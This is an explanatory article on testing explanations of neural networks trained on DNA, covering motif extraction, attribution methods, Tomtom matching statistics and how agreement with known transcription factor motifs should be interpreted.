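# Known biology as a test of explanations for neural networks trained on genomic data

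## What does a neural network learn from DNA, and what counts as known biology?

Biologists train neural networks to predict which proteins attach to a stretch of DNA, how actively a cell uses the genes nearby, and where the cell cuts the RNA it copies from that DNA. Many of these networks predict well, but their accuracy does not show which features of the sequence they rely on. Researchers therefore extract the short patterns that most affect a network's output and compare them with what earlier experiments have established. They often take agreement as proof that the explanation is right. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because an unfamiliar pattern may be noise or a discovery.

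JASPAR is an open database of the DNA patterns that proteins bind. For its latest release, described in *JASPAR 2026*, Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues (2025) trained 1,259 networks of a design called BPNet. Each network learned from one experiment that had located one human protein along the genome, and had to predict the strength of the experimental signal at each base from the DNA sequence. The team extracted the patterns behind each network's predictions, merged similar ones for the same protein and looked for the closest match among catalogued patterns. Some, such as the pattern for the much-studied protein CTCF, matched an entry in the curated part of JASPAR. Others matched only an entry that the curators keep apart as unvalidated because they have found no independent support for it. For a few proteins, the pattern matched nothing in JASPAR but did match measurements that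 other groups had made outside living cells.

If that last search had also failed, the comparison could not have shown what the pattern was. The network might have learned a binding preference nobody had measured or a quirk of the experiment, or the extraction method might have produced the pattern by itself.

In this field, a match is a similarity between a learned pattern and a database motif that passes a stated statistical threshold. A learned pattern that matches known biology is called recovered, and one without a match is called unmatched, whatever the reason. An unmatched pattern is called new only when further evidence shows that it is real biology nobody had described.

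### Genes, binding sites and splicing

DNA consists of two long strands of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, written A, C, G and T. A always sits opposite T and C opposite G, so either strand determines the other. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, a related molecule, and many of these RNA copies serve as instructions for building proteins. Only about 2% of the human genome encodes protein (Consens, Dufault and colleagues, 2025, *Transformers and genome language models*), and the functions of the rest are still poorly understood.

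Part of that remainder controls genes. A promoter lies at the start of a gene, where copying begins. An enhancer raises a gene's output and can lie many thousands of bases away from it. Nearly all cells in a body carry the same DNA, and a liver cell differs from a neuron largely because different promoters and enhancers are active in each.

Transcription factors are proteins that bind specific short DNA sequences, often in promoters and enhancers, and help switch genes on or off. Humans have roughly 1,600 of them. A transcription factor usually binds several similar sequences, and the short, somewhat variable pattern they share is called its motif. The motif of the protein GATA1, for example, is about six bases long. Where a transcription factor binds in a living cell depends on more than its motif. The bases on either side of the motif (the flanking sequence) can matter, as can the order,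 spacing and orientation of neighbouring motifs (motif syntax), the other proteins present and how tightly the cell has packed the DNA.

In a separate step called splicing, the cell cuts segments called introns out of the RNA copy of a typical human gene and joins the remaining segments, called exons. The boundary between an exon and an intron is a splice site. In DNA letters, nearly every human intron begins with GT and ends with AG. But GT also occurs by chance at about one position in sixteen, so the cell must use the surrounding sequence as well to recognize a splice site.

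### How a position weight matrix scores a sequence

Databases usually store a motif as a table of numbers. As an invented example, suppose an experiment finds 16 short sites that a transcription factor binds, most of them resembling GATA. The figures in brackets below count how often each base occurs at each position. To turn a count into a score, we divide the base's frequency by 0.25, the frequency expected if all four bases were equally common, and take log₂ of the result. For example, G is in the first position at 10 of the 16 sites, a frequency of 0.625. This is 2.5 times the expected frequency, so the score is log₂(2.5), or about 1.3.

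| Base | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 (2) | 1.7 (13) | 0.0 (4) | 1.0 (8) |
| C | −1.0 (2) | −2.0 (1) | −1.0 (2) | −1.0 (2) |
| G | 1.3 (10) | −2.0 (1) | −1.0 (2) | 0.0 (4) |
| T | −1.0 (2) | −2.0 (1) | 1.0 (8) | −1.0 (2) |

The scores form a position weight matrix. To search the sequence CGATGC, a program slides a four-base window along it and adds up the scores in each window. The window CGAT gets −1.0 − 2.0 + 0.0 − 1.0 = −4.0. GATG gets 1.3 + 1.7 + 1.0 + 0.0 = 4.0, and ATGC gets −5.0. GATG is the best candidate, and its score means it is about 2⁴, or 16, times as likely among the factor's binding sites as in random DNA. The best possible sequence, GATA, scores 5.0.

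Whether 4.0 is enough depends on a threshold the user sets. Three of the 256 possible four-base sequences (GATA, GATG and GAAA) score at least 4.0, so random DNA would contain one at about every 85th position, or at tens of millions of places in the human genome. Most real motifs are longer than four bases, but they are still short enough to occur often by chance, and the protein binds only a minority of a motif's occurrences.

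Adding up the scores also assumes that each base contributes independently of its neighbours. Ovek Baydar and colleagues list this among the well-known limits of such matrices, which also ignore the surrounding genome. Good matrices can also look vague. Jolma, Laverty and colleagues (2026), in *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity*, found dozens of transcription factors whose best-performing matrix had few or no positions where one base was strictly necessary. Artificially sharpening these matrices almost always made their predictions worse. Vagueness alone therefore does not make a pattern from a network a worse candidate.

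### Two kinds of network

A sequence-to-function model learns to predict a laboratory measurement from DNA or RNA sequence. During training the network makes a prediction for a stretch of genome, an algorithm compares the prediction with the real measurement, and the algorithm then adjusts the network's internal weights to shrink the error. A current example is AlphaGenome 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2026. As Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, describe it, the network takes in one million bases of human or mouse DNA together with a condition, meaning a tissue, cell type or cell state. For that condition it predicts the results of many kinds of experiment:

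- how much RNA the cell makes from each position, where copying starts and which splice sites the cell joins;
- how accessible each stretch of DNA is to proteins;
- where transcription factors bind, which researchers measure with a method called ChIP-seq (an antibody pulls out one protein with its DNA still attached, and sequencing that DNA shows where the protein sat);
- chemical marks on the DNA and on the histones, the proteins around which DNA winds;
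- which distant stretches of DNA the folding of the chromosome brings into contact.

The team first trained eight networks on experimental measurements, then trained the final network to reproduce their averaged predictions on randomly mutated sequences. This second step gave the final network the eight networks' combined accuracy on genetic variants.

Because the training target is a measurement, such a network also learns the biases of the measurement method. ATAC-seq, a common test of accessibility, uses an enzyme called Tn5 that inserts into open DNA but prefers some sequences to others. A network can learn this preference as if it were biology. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that modellers can partly correct for Tn5, but many other such distortions remain poorly characterised.

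A genome language model trains on raw genome sequence, without laboratory labels. It learns either to fill in bases hidden during training or to predict the next base from those before it. Evo 2 does the latter. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), it was trained on 9 trillion bases from all domains of life and can read up to one million bases at a time. Its largest version has 40 billion adjustable weights, according to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*. Although Evo 2 was trained without labels marking where genes begin, researchers found representations in its internal activity associated with exon–intron boundaries and transcription factor binding sites. They did this partly by splitting that activity into simpler components called sparse autoencoder features.

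Genome language models often learn less about human regulatory DNA than sequence-to-function models do. Nagai and colleagues attribute this to the way evolution acts on regulatory DNA. In a protein, natural selection keeps particular positions fairly constant, so the surviving sequences give strong evidence of which positions matter. In an enhancer, selection acts mostly on the output, which many different sequences can produce. The few bases that matter are scattered among many that don't, so most of the training of a network that has to predict every base goes toward bases that don't matter.

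Researchers also compare the two kinds of network with known biology in different ways. A researcher who trains a network on CTCF binding knows beforehand which motif should appear. A researcher studying a feature inside Evo 2 has no such expectation and has to search a large body of annotation for a match.

### What biologists know, and about which proteins

"Known biology" in these comparisons includes motif databases and genome annotation (maps of where genes, exons, splice sites and enhancers lie). It also includes laboratory results, such as experiments that place thousands of sequences beside a test gene and measure its output, and textbook rules, such as the GT and AG at the ends of introns.

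The catalogue of known motifs keeps changing. For the 2026 release, JASPAR's curators examined 11,565 candidate motifs by hand. They admit a motif to the main collection only if the literature offers independent support. That collection now holds 2,633 motifs from several groups of organisms, and the unvalidated collection holds another 1,231. The curators also promoted 41 motifs from unvalidated to validated and demoted 12. A separate collection in the release contains 353 patterns for 240 human proteins, all extracted from the BPNet networks. Ovek Baydar and colleagues acknowledge that they validated these patterns by matching them with existing matrices. The patterns were therefore selected to agree with earlier measurements, so citing them later as independent evidence that networks find known motifs would be circular.

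Catalogues of known motifs have large gaps, though these are closing. A 2018 survey found that over a quarter of the estimated 1,600 human transcription factors had no established motif. Jolma and colleagues tested 332 of the poorly characterised ones in more than 4,000 experiments. They accepted a motif only when at least two laboratory methods gave similar results and the motif from one predicted the data from the other, and 177 proteins passed. Together with recent work by other groups, this brings the number of human transcription factors with a known motif to 1,421. Another 175 candidates still lack one, and the team suspects that 83 of them are not transcription factors. The project added about 130 distinct motifs to those known for humans. A pattern learned by a network that matched nothing in an older catalogue may match one of these, even though the network has not changed.

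Catalogues can contain errors as well as gaps. One of the project's methods selects the sequences that a protein binds best from a pool of synthetic DNA. In these experiments, the sequence ACGACG kept appearing for different proteins. It matched a fixed piece that every synthetic molecule carried. The team compiled a list of such artefacts and filtered them out. A database that included them would give a false match to any network trained on data with the same fault.

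Research attention has also been very uneven. Tahara and Ozaki (2025), in *Unmeasured human transcription factor ChIP-seq data shape functional genomics*, counted 27,865 human binding experiments in the largest public collection and measured how unevenly they were distributed using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for a perfectly even spread to 1 for total concentration. The coefficient was 0.77 across proteins and 0.82 across cell types. If laboratories had measured every transcription factor in every cell type that produces it, the figure for proteins would have been 0.47. Of the transcription factors produced in a tissue class, the share with no binding experiment there ranges from about half in blood to more than 80% in muscle, pancreas and placenta. *Mechanisms of Binding Specificity among bHLH Transcription Factors* (2021) found 73 human datasets for the cancer-related protein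 MYC and none for 32 other proteins in its family.

Biologists seem to have chosen which proteins to study more by popularity than by importance. Tahara and Ozaki found that the number of experiments on a protein rose with the number of publications about it (a rank correlation of 0.69). They also found that when researchers removed or suppressed transcription factors, the unmeasured ones altered the activity of about as many genes as the measured ones.

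Sequence-to-function models learn largely from the same sort of public experiments that supply the motif databases, so a network has usually had the most training data for the proteins whose motifs the databases describe best. A high match rate for CTCF and other well-studied proteins is therefore a poor guide to how well the same method would do on a protein with only two datasets.

### Faithful, true and known

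We can ask three separate questions about a pattern extracted from a network. Is the explanation faithful, meaning that the network uses the pattern? Is the pattern true of the cell? Did biologists already know it?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw the distinction that matters most here, between faithful and plausible explanations. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, and biologists are mostly convinced by agreement with what experts already believe. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, since "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". They also warn against testing faithfulness with correct answers that humans supply, because a network can be wrong, and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should look wrong. A motif database is a set of such answers. It is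 better than opinion because it rests on experiments, but those experiments were on proteins and DNA, so they give no direct information about the network.

Faithfulness is hard to establish by other means too. Researchers cannot directly observe a network's decision process, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

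An explanation's faithfulness to the network can even conflict with its truth about the world. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a simple model to predict whether people would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. They then explained the model with two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input variables. One version gave body mass index no credit, which correctly describes the model. The other gave it some credit because it is correlated with variables the model uses.

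Crediting variables that the network doesn't use can be useful for a different purpose. A second experiment used real gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that gives credit to unused but correlated variables recovered more of those 40 genes than the other version did. A researcher looking for candidates for the next experiment may reasonably prefer it, as long as nobody presents the list as a description of the network.

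The table gives some of the ways in which the answers come apart for DNA.

| What the explanation reports | Faithful to the network? | True of the cell? | Already known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CTCF motif, when the network relies on it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The SP1 motif, when the network relies only on the overall share of G and C | No | Yes | Yes |
| The sequence preference of the Tn5 enzyme, when the network relies on it | Yes | No | Yes, as an assay bias |
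| The motif of a protein that nobody has tested, when the network relies on it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A pattern that the extraction method produced by itself | No | No | No |

The SP1 row is a problem because a comparison with a database cannot distinguish it from the CTCF row. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) found a similar problem in *Position*, a paper on how researchers evaluate explanations of genomic networks. They tested agreement with biology by measuring how much the highest-scoring stretch of each sequence overlapped the annotated binding site. They tested faithfulness by hiding bases from the network, starting with those ranked most important, and measuring how much the prediction fell. On the network for which they give the fullest results, all five explanation methods did reasonably well for CTCF, with a typical overlap of more than half. For SP1, which binds DNA rich in G and C, and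 TBP, which binds DNA rich in A and T, the overlap was close to zero in the vast majority of sequences.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that background composition confounds the explanations. If the network predicts SP1 binding from composition, an explanation that misses the motif may be accurate, and one that highlights it would be plausible but wrong. Their hiding test does not settle this, because the prediction stayed high for both proteins as they hid the top-ranked bases. That would happen if the methods had ranked the wrong bases or if the network used the whole sequence at once.

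## How are learned patterns extracted and compared with known motifs?

Researchers extract motifs from a trained network in two main ways: they read the first layer's weights, which resemble position weight matrices, or they score every base in thousands of input sequences and collect the stretches that score highly. Both methods produce a small table of base preferences, which a search program compares with a motif database. Researchers must choose settings at every step, and these choices change how many patterns match.

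### Reading a filter as a motif

Nearly all of these networks begin with a convolutional layer, a set of up to several hundred filters. A filter is a table of weights, one for each base at each of a fixed number of positions, typically 10 to 25. The network scans a sequence with the filter as a program does with a position weight matrix, adding up the weights in each window:

activation at position i = Σₘ w(m, base at position i + m)

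It is therefore tempting to read the filter directly as a motif. But the scores in a database matrix come from base frequencies, while training can settle on any weights that help the prediction. Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016), in *Basset*, got round this by describing each filter through the sequences that activate it. Their network, Basset, predicts from 600 bases of DNA how accessible that stretch is in 164 cell types, and its first layer has 300 filters. The procedure has three steps:

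1. Run many sequences through the network and record the filter's highest activation.
2. Collect every stretch on which the activation exceeds half of that maximum. The stretches all have the filter's length, so they line up without further work.
3. Count the bases at each position and convert the counts into a position weight matrix.

The cut-off in step 2 can change the motif considerably. Suppose a filter has the same weights as the invented GATA matrix described earlier, so its maximum is 5.0. With the cut-off at 90% of the maximum, only GATA passes and the motif allows no variation. At 70%, GATG and GAAA pass too. At 50%, eleven four-base sequences pass, and only the A in the second position never varies. Among published models, Basset used 50%, and *DeepCAGE* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2022), another predictor of accessibility, used 70%. *DeepHistone*, which predicts chemical marks on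 histones, used 90% of the highest activation within the same sequence.

A larger problem is that a motif may be spread across several filters. The binding site of CTCF is 19 bases long, and Basset learned 12 filters for it, each covering an overlapping portion or a variant. Later layers can assemble these pieces, so the split does not hurt the network, but a researcher who reads the filters one by one sees only fragments. Nagai and colleagues conclude that ordinary first-layer filters do not reliably learn motifs. Some designs encourage single filters to learn whole motifs. One is wide pooling, which keeps only the highest activation within each large window. Later layers then lack the exact position of each piece and cannot easily assemble them, which favours filters that hold the entire motif.

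### Scoring single bases

Attribution scores avoid this problem because they describe the whole network's output, wherever in the network the motif is represented. Here, f(x) is the prediction for a sequence x. The network receives each position in the sequence as four numbers, 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the other three, and xᵢ is one of these numbers.

In silico mutagenesis is the most direct method. It replaces the base at position i with another base b and records the change:

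Δ(i, b) = f(x with base b at position i) − f(x)

Kelley and colleagues summarised the three possible changes at each position with a loss score (the largest decrease in the prediction) and a gain score (the largest increase). In one region that is accessible in embryonic stem cells, high loss scores clustered on TGASTCA, where S means C or G. This is the motif of the AP-1 proteins, two of which separate experiments had found bound there. Across the genome, though, loss scores correlated only weakly (0.19) with how conserved each base was in evolution. The method is also slow, because it needs three extra predictions per base, or 1,800 for a 600-base input and three million for a one-million-base input.

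Gradients are much cheaper, since one backward pass through the network gives the score of every base:

Gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient is the slope of the prediction at the actual sequence. *Deep Motif Dashboard* (Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues, 2016) used the gradient's absolute value to find motifs, keeping the nine-base stretch with the highest total from each of 500 bound sequences per protein. But a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, and a base cannot change partway from A to G. Nagai and colleagues note that gradients therefore pick up spurious components, which appear as noise in the scores.

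In silico mutagenesis and gradients can also both miss redundant motifs. Suppose a sequence contains two copies of a motif and one copy is enough for the full prediction. We can write the prediction as f = min(1, c₁ + c₂), where each c is 1 if that copy is present and 0 if not. Destroying either copy leaves the other, so the prediction stays at 1 and the mutation scores zero. The gradient is also zero, because c₁ + c₂ is past the point where the output stops rising. Both methods therefore assign no importance to either copy, although removing both would reduce the prediction to 0.

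Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with this by comparing the sequence with a baseline input x′:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope along a straight path from the baseline (α = 0) to the real sequence (α = 1). In the example, if the baseline has neither copy of the motif, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each copy scores 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the predictions for the sequence and the baseline. In general, the sum of all the scores equals f(x) − f(x′).

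DeepLIFT reaches a similar result in a single backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, replaced the slope at each step inside the network with a ratio, the change in that step's output divided by the change in its input, both relative to a reference sequence r. Multiplying these ratios back through the layers gives a multiplier mᵢ for each input:

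Cᵢ = mᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ), with ΣCᵢ = f(x) − f(r)

In the example, the input to the last step rises from 0 to 2 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is ½ and each copy again scores 0.5. DeepLIFT also has a variant that treats positive and negative contributions separately, which can reveal dependencies that the simple ratio misses. DeepSHAP, a common extension, averages the scores over several references. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), these averages approximate Shapley values.

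The user chooses the reference, and that choice determines what the scores can show. A common reference for DNA is a shuffled copy of the sequence, which has the same share of G and C as the original. If the network relied only on that share, as it may for SP1, the two predictions would be the same and the scores would have to sum to zero. With a reference of all zeros, the Gs and Cs would instead receive credit. Both results are valid because each is relative to a different reference.

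None of these scores describes how bases act together, a limit that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan acknowledge in their own method. Each method also explains only a single number, so when a network predicts a signal at each base, researchers must first reduce those predictions to one value. Nagai and colleagues warn that this reduction can strongly affect the scores. Partly for these reasons, the methods often disagree about the same sequence.

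### From scores to motifs

Attribution scores belong to one sequence at a time, whereas a motif is something that recurs across thousands of them. The usual tool for finding the recurring patterns is TF-MoDISco, which Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*. In outline, it works as follows:

1. It cuts out the short stretches where the scores are unusually high. Researchers call these stretches seqlets.
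2. It compares the seqlets with one another and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. It aligns the seqlets in each cluster, shifting them and reading them from the opposite strand where necessary.
4. It averages each cluster into a motif.

The last step can produce two tables. Averaging the bases gives a frequency matrix like those in the databases. Averaging the attribution scores gives a contribution weight matrix, which shows how much each position contributes to the network's prediction. For example, if a T nearly always follows the motif in the genome but has no effect on the prediction, it appears in the frequency matrix but is almost absent from the contribution weight matrix.

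Whether TF-MoDISco improves on reading filters depends on the network. *ExplaiNN* (Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on networks that predict the binding of 50 transcription factors, which have 33 distinct types of motif between them. DanQ, a network design from 2016, pools over windows of 13 positions. Reading its filters recovered 19 of the 33 types, and TF-MoDISco with DeepLIFT scores recovered 20, as expected if wide pooling favours whole motifs. A design adapted from Basset, with windows of 3, recovered fewer types.

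Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) report in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* that extracting motifs through attribution scores usually takes more than ten times as long as training the network. In their tests, TF-MoDISco found many of the relevant motifs but also produced many duplicates and many patterns that matched nothing relevant. They were comparing it with their own design, but noisy scores would plausibly produce such duplicates and irrelevant patterns, since a clustering program groups recurring noise as readily as recurring signal.

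### Searching a database with Tomtom

The standard search program is Tomtom, which Gupta, Stamatoyannopoulos and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Quantifying similarity between motifs*. It compares a query motif with every motif in a database, column by column. By default it measures the similarity of two columns X and Y, each holding four base frequencies, as a negative distance:

s(X, Y) = −√Σ(Xₐ − Yₐ)², summed over the four bases a

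The first column of the GATA example has G at a frequency of 0.625 and the other bases at 0.125 each. Its similarity to a column with G at 0.7 and the others at 0.1 is −0.09, close to the score for identical columns, 0. Its similarity to a column with A at 0.7 and the others at 0.1 is −0.78.

Tomtom adds up these similarities over the overlapping columns, and it tries every possible offset between the two motifs on both strands. A raw sum is hard to interpret, because its size depends on how many columns overlap and on how ordinary they are. The program therefore compares each query column with all the columns in the database, which gives the distribution of scores to expect by chance. From this it calculates a p-value for each alignment, meaning the probability that a chance alignment would score at least as well. It keeps the smallest of these, P*, and corrects for the number of alignments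 it tried, N:

p = 1 − (1 − P*)ᴺ

This is the p-value for one pair of motifs. The search covers the whole database, however, so Tomtom also reports an E-value:

E = p × number of motifs in the database

The E-value is the number of matches at least this good that one would expect if the database contained only random motifs.

Suppose the best of 40 alignments between a learned pattern and a database motif has a P* of 0.0001. The p-value for the match is then 1 − 0.9999⁴⁰, or about 0.004. The vertebrate collection in JASPAR 2020 holds 746 motifs, so the E-value is 0.004 × 746, or about 3. This means that a meaningless pattern would have, on average, about three matches this good. In JASPAR 2024, which has 2,346 entries according to *Tomtom-lite* (Schreiber, 2025), it would have about nine. To reach an E-value of 0.05, the match would need a p-value of about 0.00007 in the smaller collection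 and 0.00002 in the larger.

Many researchers use a q-value instead. It estimates the share of false matches among all matches at least as good as a given one, so a researcher who accepts everything up to q = 0.1 should expect about one in ten to be false. The q-value can be far more lenient than the E-value. Suppose 30 of the 746 motifs match the pattern at p = 0.004 or better. About three would do so by chance, so q is about 0.1 for the match whose E-value was 3. This can easily happen because databases contain nearly identical motifs from large protein families, and a pattern that resembles one of them also resembles the others.

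Gupta and colleagues checked Tomtom's statistics by searching with database motifs whose columns they had scrambled. Across 291,000 comparisons, the p-values were rarely off by more than a factor of two. The researchers also rebuilt JASPAR motifs from small samples of their binding sites. Tomtom found the original motif at E ≤ 0.01 in 92.7% of searches with five sites and 99.0% with ten. Tomtom should therefore usually find the match when a network has learned a whole catalogued motif. Fragments are harder to match because fewer informative columns give less evidence. Kelley and colleagues found that many of Basset's filters covered part of a known motif, but the matches were no longer significant once they corrected for the size of the search.

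### Early match rates

Early papers often reported what share of a network's patterns matched known motifs in a database, and readers took the share as a sign of how much biology the network had learned. In Basset, 45% of the 300 filters matched. Liu and colleagues matched 48 of DeepCAGE's 160 filters, or 30%. *KDeep*, a later predictor of binding sites, reports matches for 181 of its 320 filters, or 57%. In *Genetic Architect*, Deming, Targ and colleagues (2016) extracted patterns from an attention layer, which assigns a weight to each position in the sequence, rather than from filters. For each protein, they averaged the ten bases around the highest weight in each of 100 sequences.

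| Network | Patterns tested | Database | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basset | 300 filters | CIS-BP, human motifs | q ≤ 0.1 | 45% matched |
| DeepCAGE | 160 filters | JASPAR 2018 | E ≤ 0.05 | 48 matched |
| Genetic Architect | Attention peaks for 57 proteins with a JASPAR motif | JASPAR | q < 0.5 | 30 matched the right protein |
| KDeep | 320 filters | Known DNA motifs | E < 0.01 | 181 matched |

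*KDeep* reports 101 matches to known motifs for DanQ. That would be under a third of DanQ's 320 filters, but the figure comes from a competitor's comparison and deserves some caution.

These percentages can't be used to rank the networks, if only because the thresholds differ too much. At E ≤ 0.05, 160 meaningless filters would produce about eight matches by chance, so most of DeepCAGE's 48 are probably sound. At q < 0.5, up to half of the accepted matches could be false. Deming and colleagues partly made up for this by requiring the motif to belong to the protein on which they had trained the network. Counting a match to any transcription factor raised the result from 30 to 39 of 57. Accepting the right motif from any of the three most common sequences, instead of the single average, raised it to 42.

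Match rates also differ in what they count. Basset's twelve CTCF filters count as twelve matches, though they represent one protein. Some of its unmatched filters detected stretches of A and T or the overall share of G and C, which influenced the predictions but aren't listed in motif databases. The network's design can also change the count on the same task. A version of KDeep with an attention layer produced 113 matches instead of 181 at the same threshold.

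Training is partly random, so a match can also vary between runs. For *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets*, researchers trained 1,000 networks and kept the motifs that matched in at least 50 of them, at a false discovery rate of 5%. This check is useful but lenient, because a motif could pass while being absent from 95% of the networks.

### Current practice

For large sequence-to-function models, researchers now usually compute attribution scores, then either cluster the results or search a motif database directly. In an example from Schreiber, DeepLIFT scores for ChromBPNet, a network that predicts chromatin accessibility, yielded 634,776 seqlets from the 203,804 accessible regions of K562, a leukaemia cell line. Tomtom-lite, Schreiber's faster version of Tomtom, compared them all with the JASPAR 2024 motif database in about 20 minutes.

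Searching with single seqlets skips the clustering step but can produce many false matches. In a search of that size, even a cut-off of p = 0.0001 would let through about 149,000 matches if no seqlet resembled any motif. The 15 most frequent labels in Schreiber's example include PAX6, a protein best known for its role in the developing eye. In blood cells, that label may well reflect another protein's similar motif. Clustering first gives far fewer queries, each averaged over many examples.

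The toolkit *DeepGeSeq* still interprets first-layer filters by converting them into matrices and accepting Tomtom matches at p < 0.05. In a comparison against 746 motifs, about 37 would match each filter by chance at that threshold, so almost any filter would get a label.

Other researchers start from known motifs. In *Discovering differential genome sequence activity with interpretable and efficient deep learning*, Hammelman and Gifford (2021) inserted catalogued motifs into background sequences and measured the average change in the model's prediction. This approach is closely related to global importance analysis. It needs no database search, but it can only test patterns that someone has already thought of.

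### Networks with readable motifs

Some researchers instead design the network so that its filters can be read directly as motifs. ExplaiNN, by Novakovsky and colleagues, consists of many small, separate units. Each unit has one filter, 19 bases long, and a few further layers that turn the filter's activations into a single number. The prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers, so a researcher can use Tomtom to match each filter to known motifs and see how much its unit contributes. ExplaiNN recovered 19 of the 33 motif types with 100 units and 21 with 300. Its accuracy was close to DanQ's.

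The weights can still be misleading. Several units with CTCF-like filters had negative weights for predicting CTCF binding, as if the motif made binding less likely. But when the team multiplied each unit's output by its weight for real sequences, the contributions were negligible.

The design that makes ExplaiNN readable also prevents it from learning how two different motifs act together, because the units that detect them never interact before the final sum. For two classes of fruit fly enhancer, its predictions correlated with measured activity at 0.61 and 0.71, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for a conventional network.

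Novakovsky and colleagues also set the network's filters to JASPAR motifs in advance and trained the rest of the network to predict accessibility in mouse immune cells. With the filters frozen, a network with 1,492 of them predicted much less accurately than one with 300 filters learned from scratch. When the team let training adjust the filters, accuracy recovered, and more than 35% of the filters changed so much that Tomtom no longer matched them to their starting motifs. One began as the motif of TFAP2C and ended up resembling that of EBF1, a protein that B cells need to keep their identity. The team's explanation is that many JASPAR motifs belong to proteins with no role in immune cells.

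ARGMINN, designed by Tseng and colleagues, keeps interactions between motifs. During training, it adds a penalty whenever two filters respond to overlapping stretches of DNA and both place weight on the shared positions. This pushes each motif into a single filter. Attention layers then combine the filters' activations, and the attention weights show which motif occurrences the network used and how far apart they are. To display a filter as a motif, the team averages the stretches of DNA that activate it most, as Kelley and colleagues did.

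In tests on laboratory data and artificial sequences with planted motifs, ARGMINN generally missed fewer relevant motifs and produced fewer duplicates than an ordinary convolutional network, ExplaiNN and TF-MoDISco. It was the most accurate predictor on the artificial data, where motifs were the only useful signal. On laboratory data, its accuracy was competitive with the others but no better.

The team also showed that a conventional filter may have little to do with the motif it seems to represent. They trained a conventional network to recognise binding by the protein SPI1 with 88% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 55% on sequences they designed to strongly activate the network's filters without containing the SPI1 motif. When they kept the motif but added stretches that suppressed the filters, accuracy fell to 48%, about chance.

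ARGMINN also produced the fewest "extraneous" motifs, the team's term for patterns that match no relevant known motif. Such patterns are certainly errors in the artificial sequences, because the researchers know every motif they planted. But in the laboratory data, a real motif missing from the catalogue would also count as extraneous, so a low count could mean either fewer errors or fewer discoveries.

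## What does a match with a known motif show?

Known motifs are mainly useful as positive controls for explanation methods. A positive control is a sample that must give a result if a test works at all. For example, a network trained on a CTCF experiment receives DNA and a measured signal, but not the CTCF motif. Suppose the network predicts binding accurately, and an explanation method then produces the 19-base pattern that biologists already knew from other experiments. Coincidence is very unlikely, because so many other 19-base patterns are possible. The network almost certainly learned the pattern from the protein's binding preference, as reflected in the data. If the method produces something else, it has probably failed on one of the easiest cases, and researchers should not trust it on a protein whose motif is unknown.

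Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because a working method seldom misses the CTCF motif, but a poor one can find it for several reasons. For example, ordinary motif-finding programs recover the motif from bound sequences without any network, so a method that ignored the network and picked out whatever recurs in the input would also pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a working method passes 95% of the time and a poor one 40%. If a researcher initially gives the method a 50% chance of working, a pass raises that to about 70%, while a failure lowers it to about 8%.

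This reasoning assumes that the network uses the motif. If the network predicts binding in some other way, a working method should not find the motif, so failing to find it is not evidence against the method.

### Motifs planted in artificial sequences

On real DNA, nobody knows exactly which patterns a network needs, so we can't count how many matches are correct. To make this possible, Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 bases and planted one to five motifs in each, drawn from the JASPAR motifs of 12 transcription factors. The network had to predict which factors' motifs each sequence contained.

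Most of Koo and Eddy's networks had the same two convolutional layers, with 30 filters of 19 bases in the first. These networks differed only in the width of the pooling window, which determines how precisely the second layer can locate each activation. Koo and Eddy trained each design five times. They turned each first-layer filter into a motif by aligning the stretches of sequence that activated it most, then used Tomtom to search for matches among JASPAR's vertebrate motifs, accepting those at E ≤ 0.1. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the network scores a sequence with the motif above one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

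| Pooling window | AUROC | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 24.0% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.7% | 88.0% |

Koo and Eddy trained five copies of each of two network designs, with 30 filters per copy, or 150 filters per design. The design with a window of 2 had 36 filters that matched a motif in JASPAR, but only one that matched a motif they had planted. The design with a window of 25 had 148 filters that matched a motif in JASPAR and 147 that matched a planted motif. The two designs were almost equally accurate.

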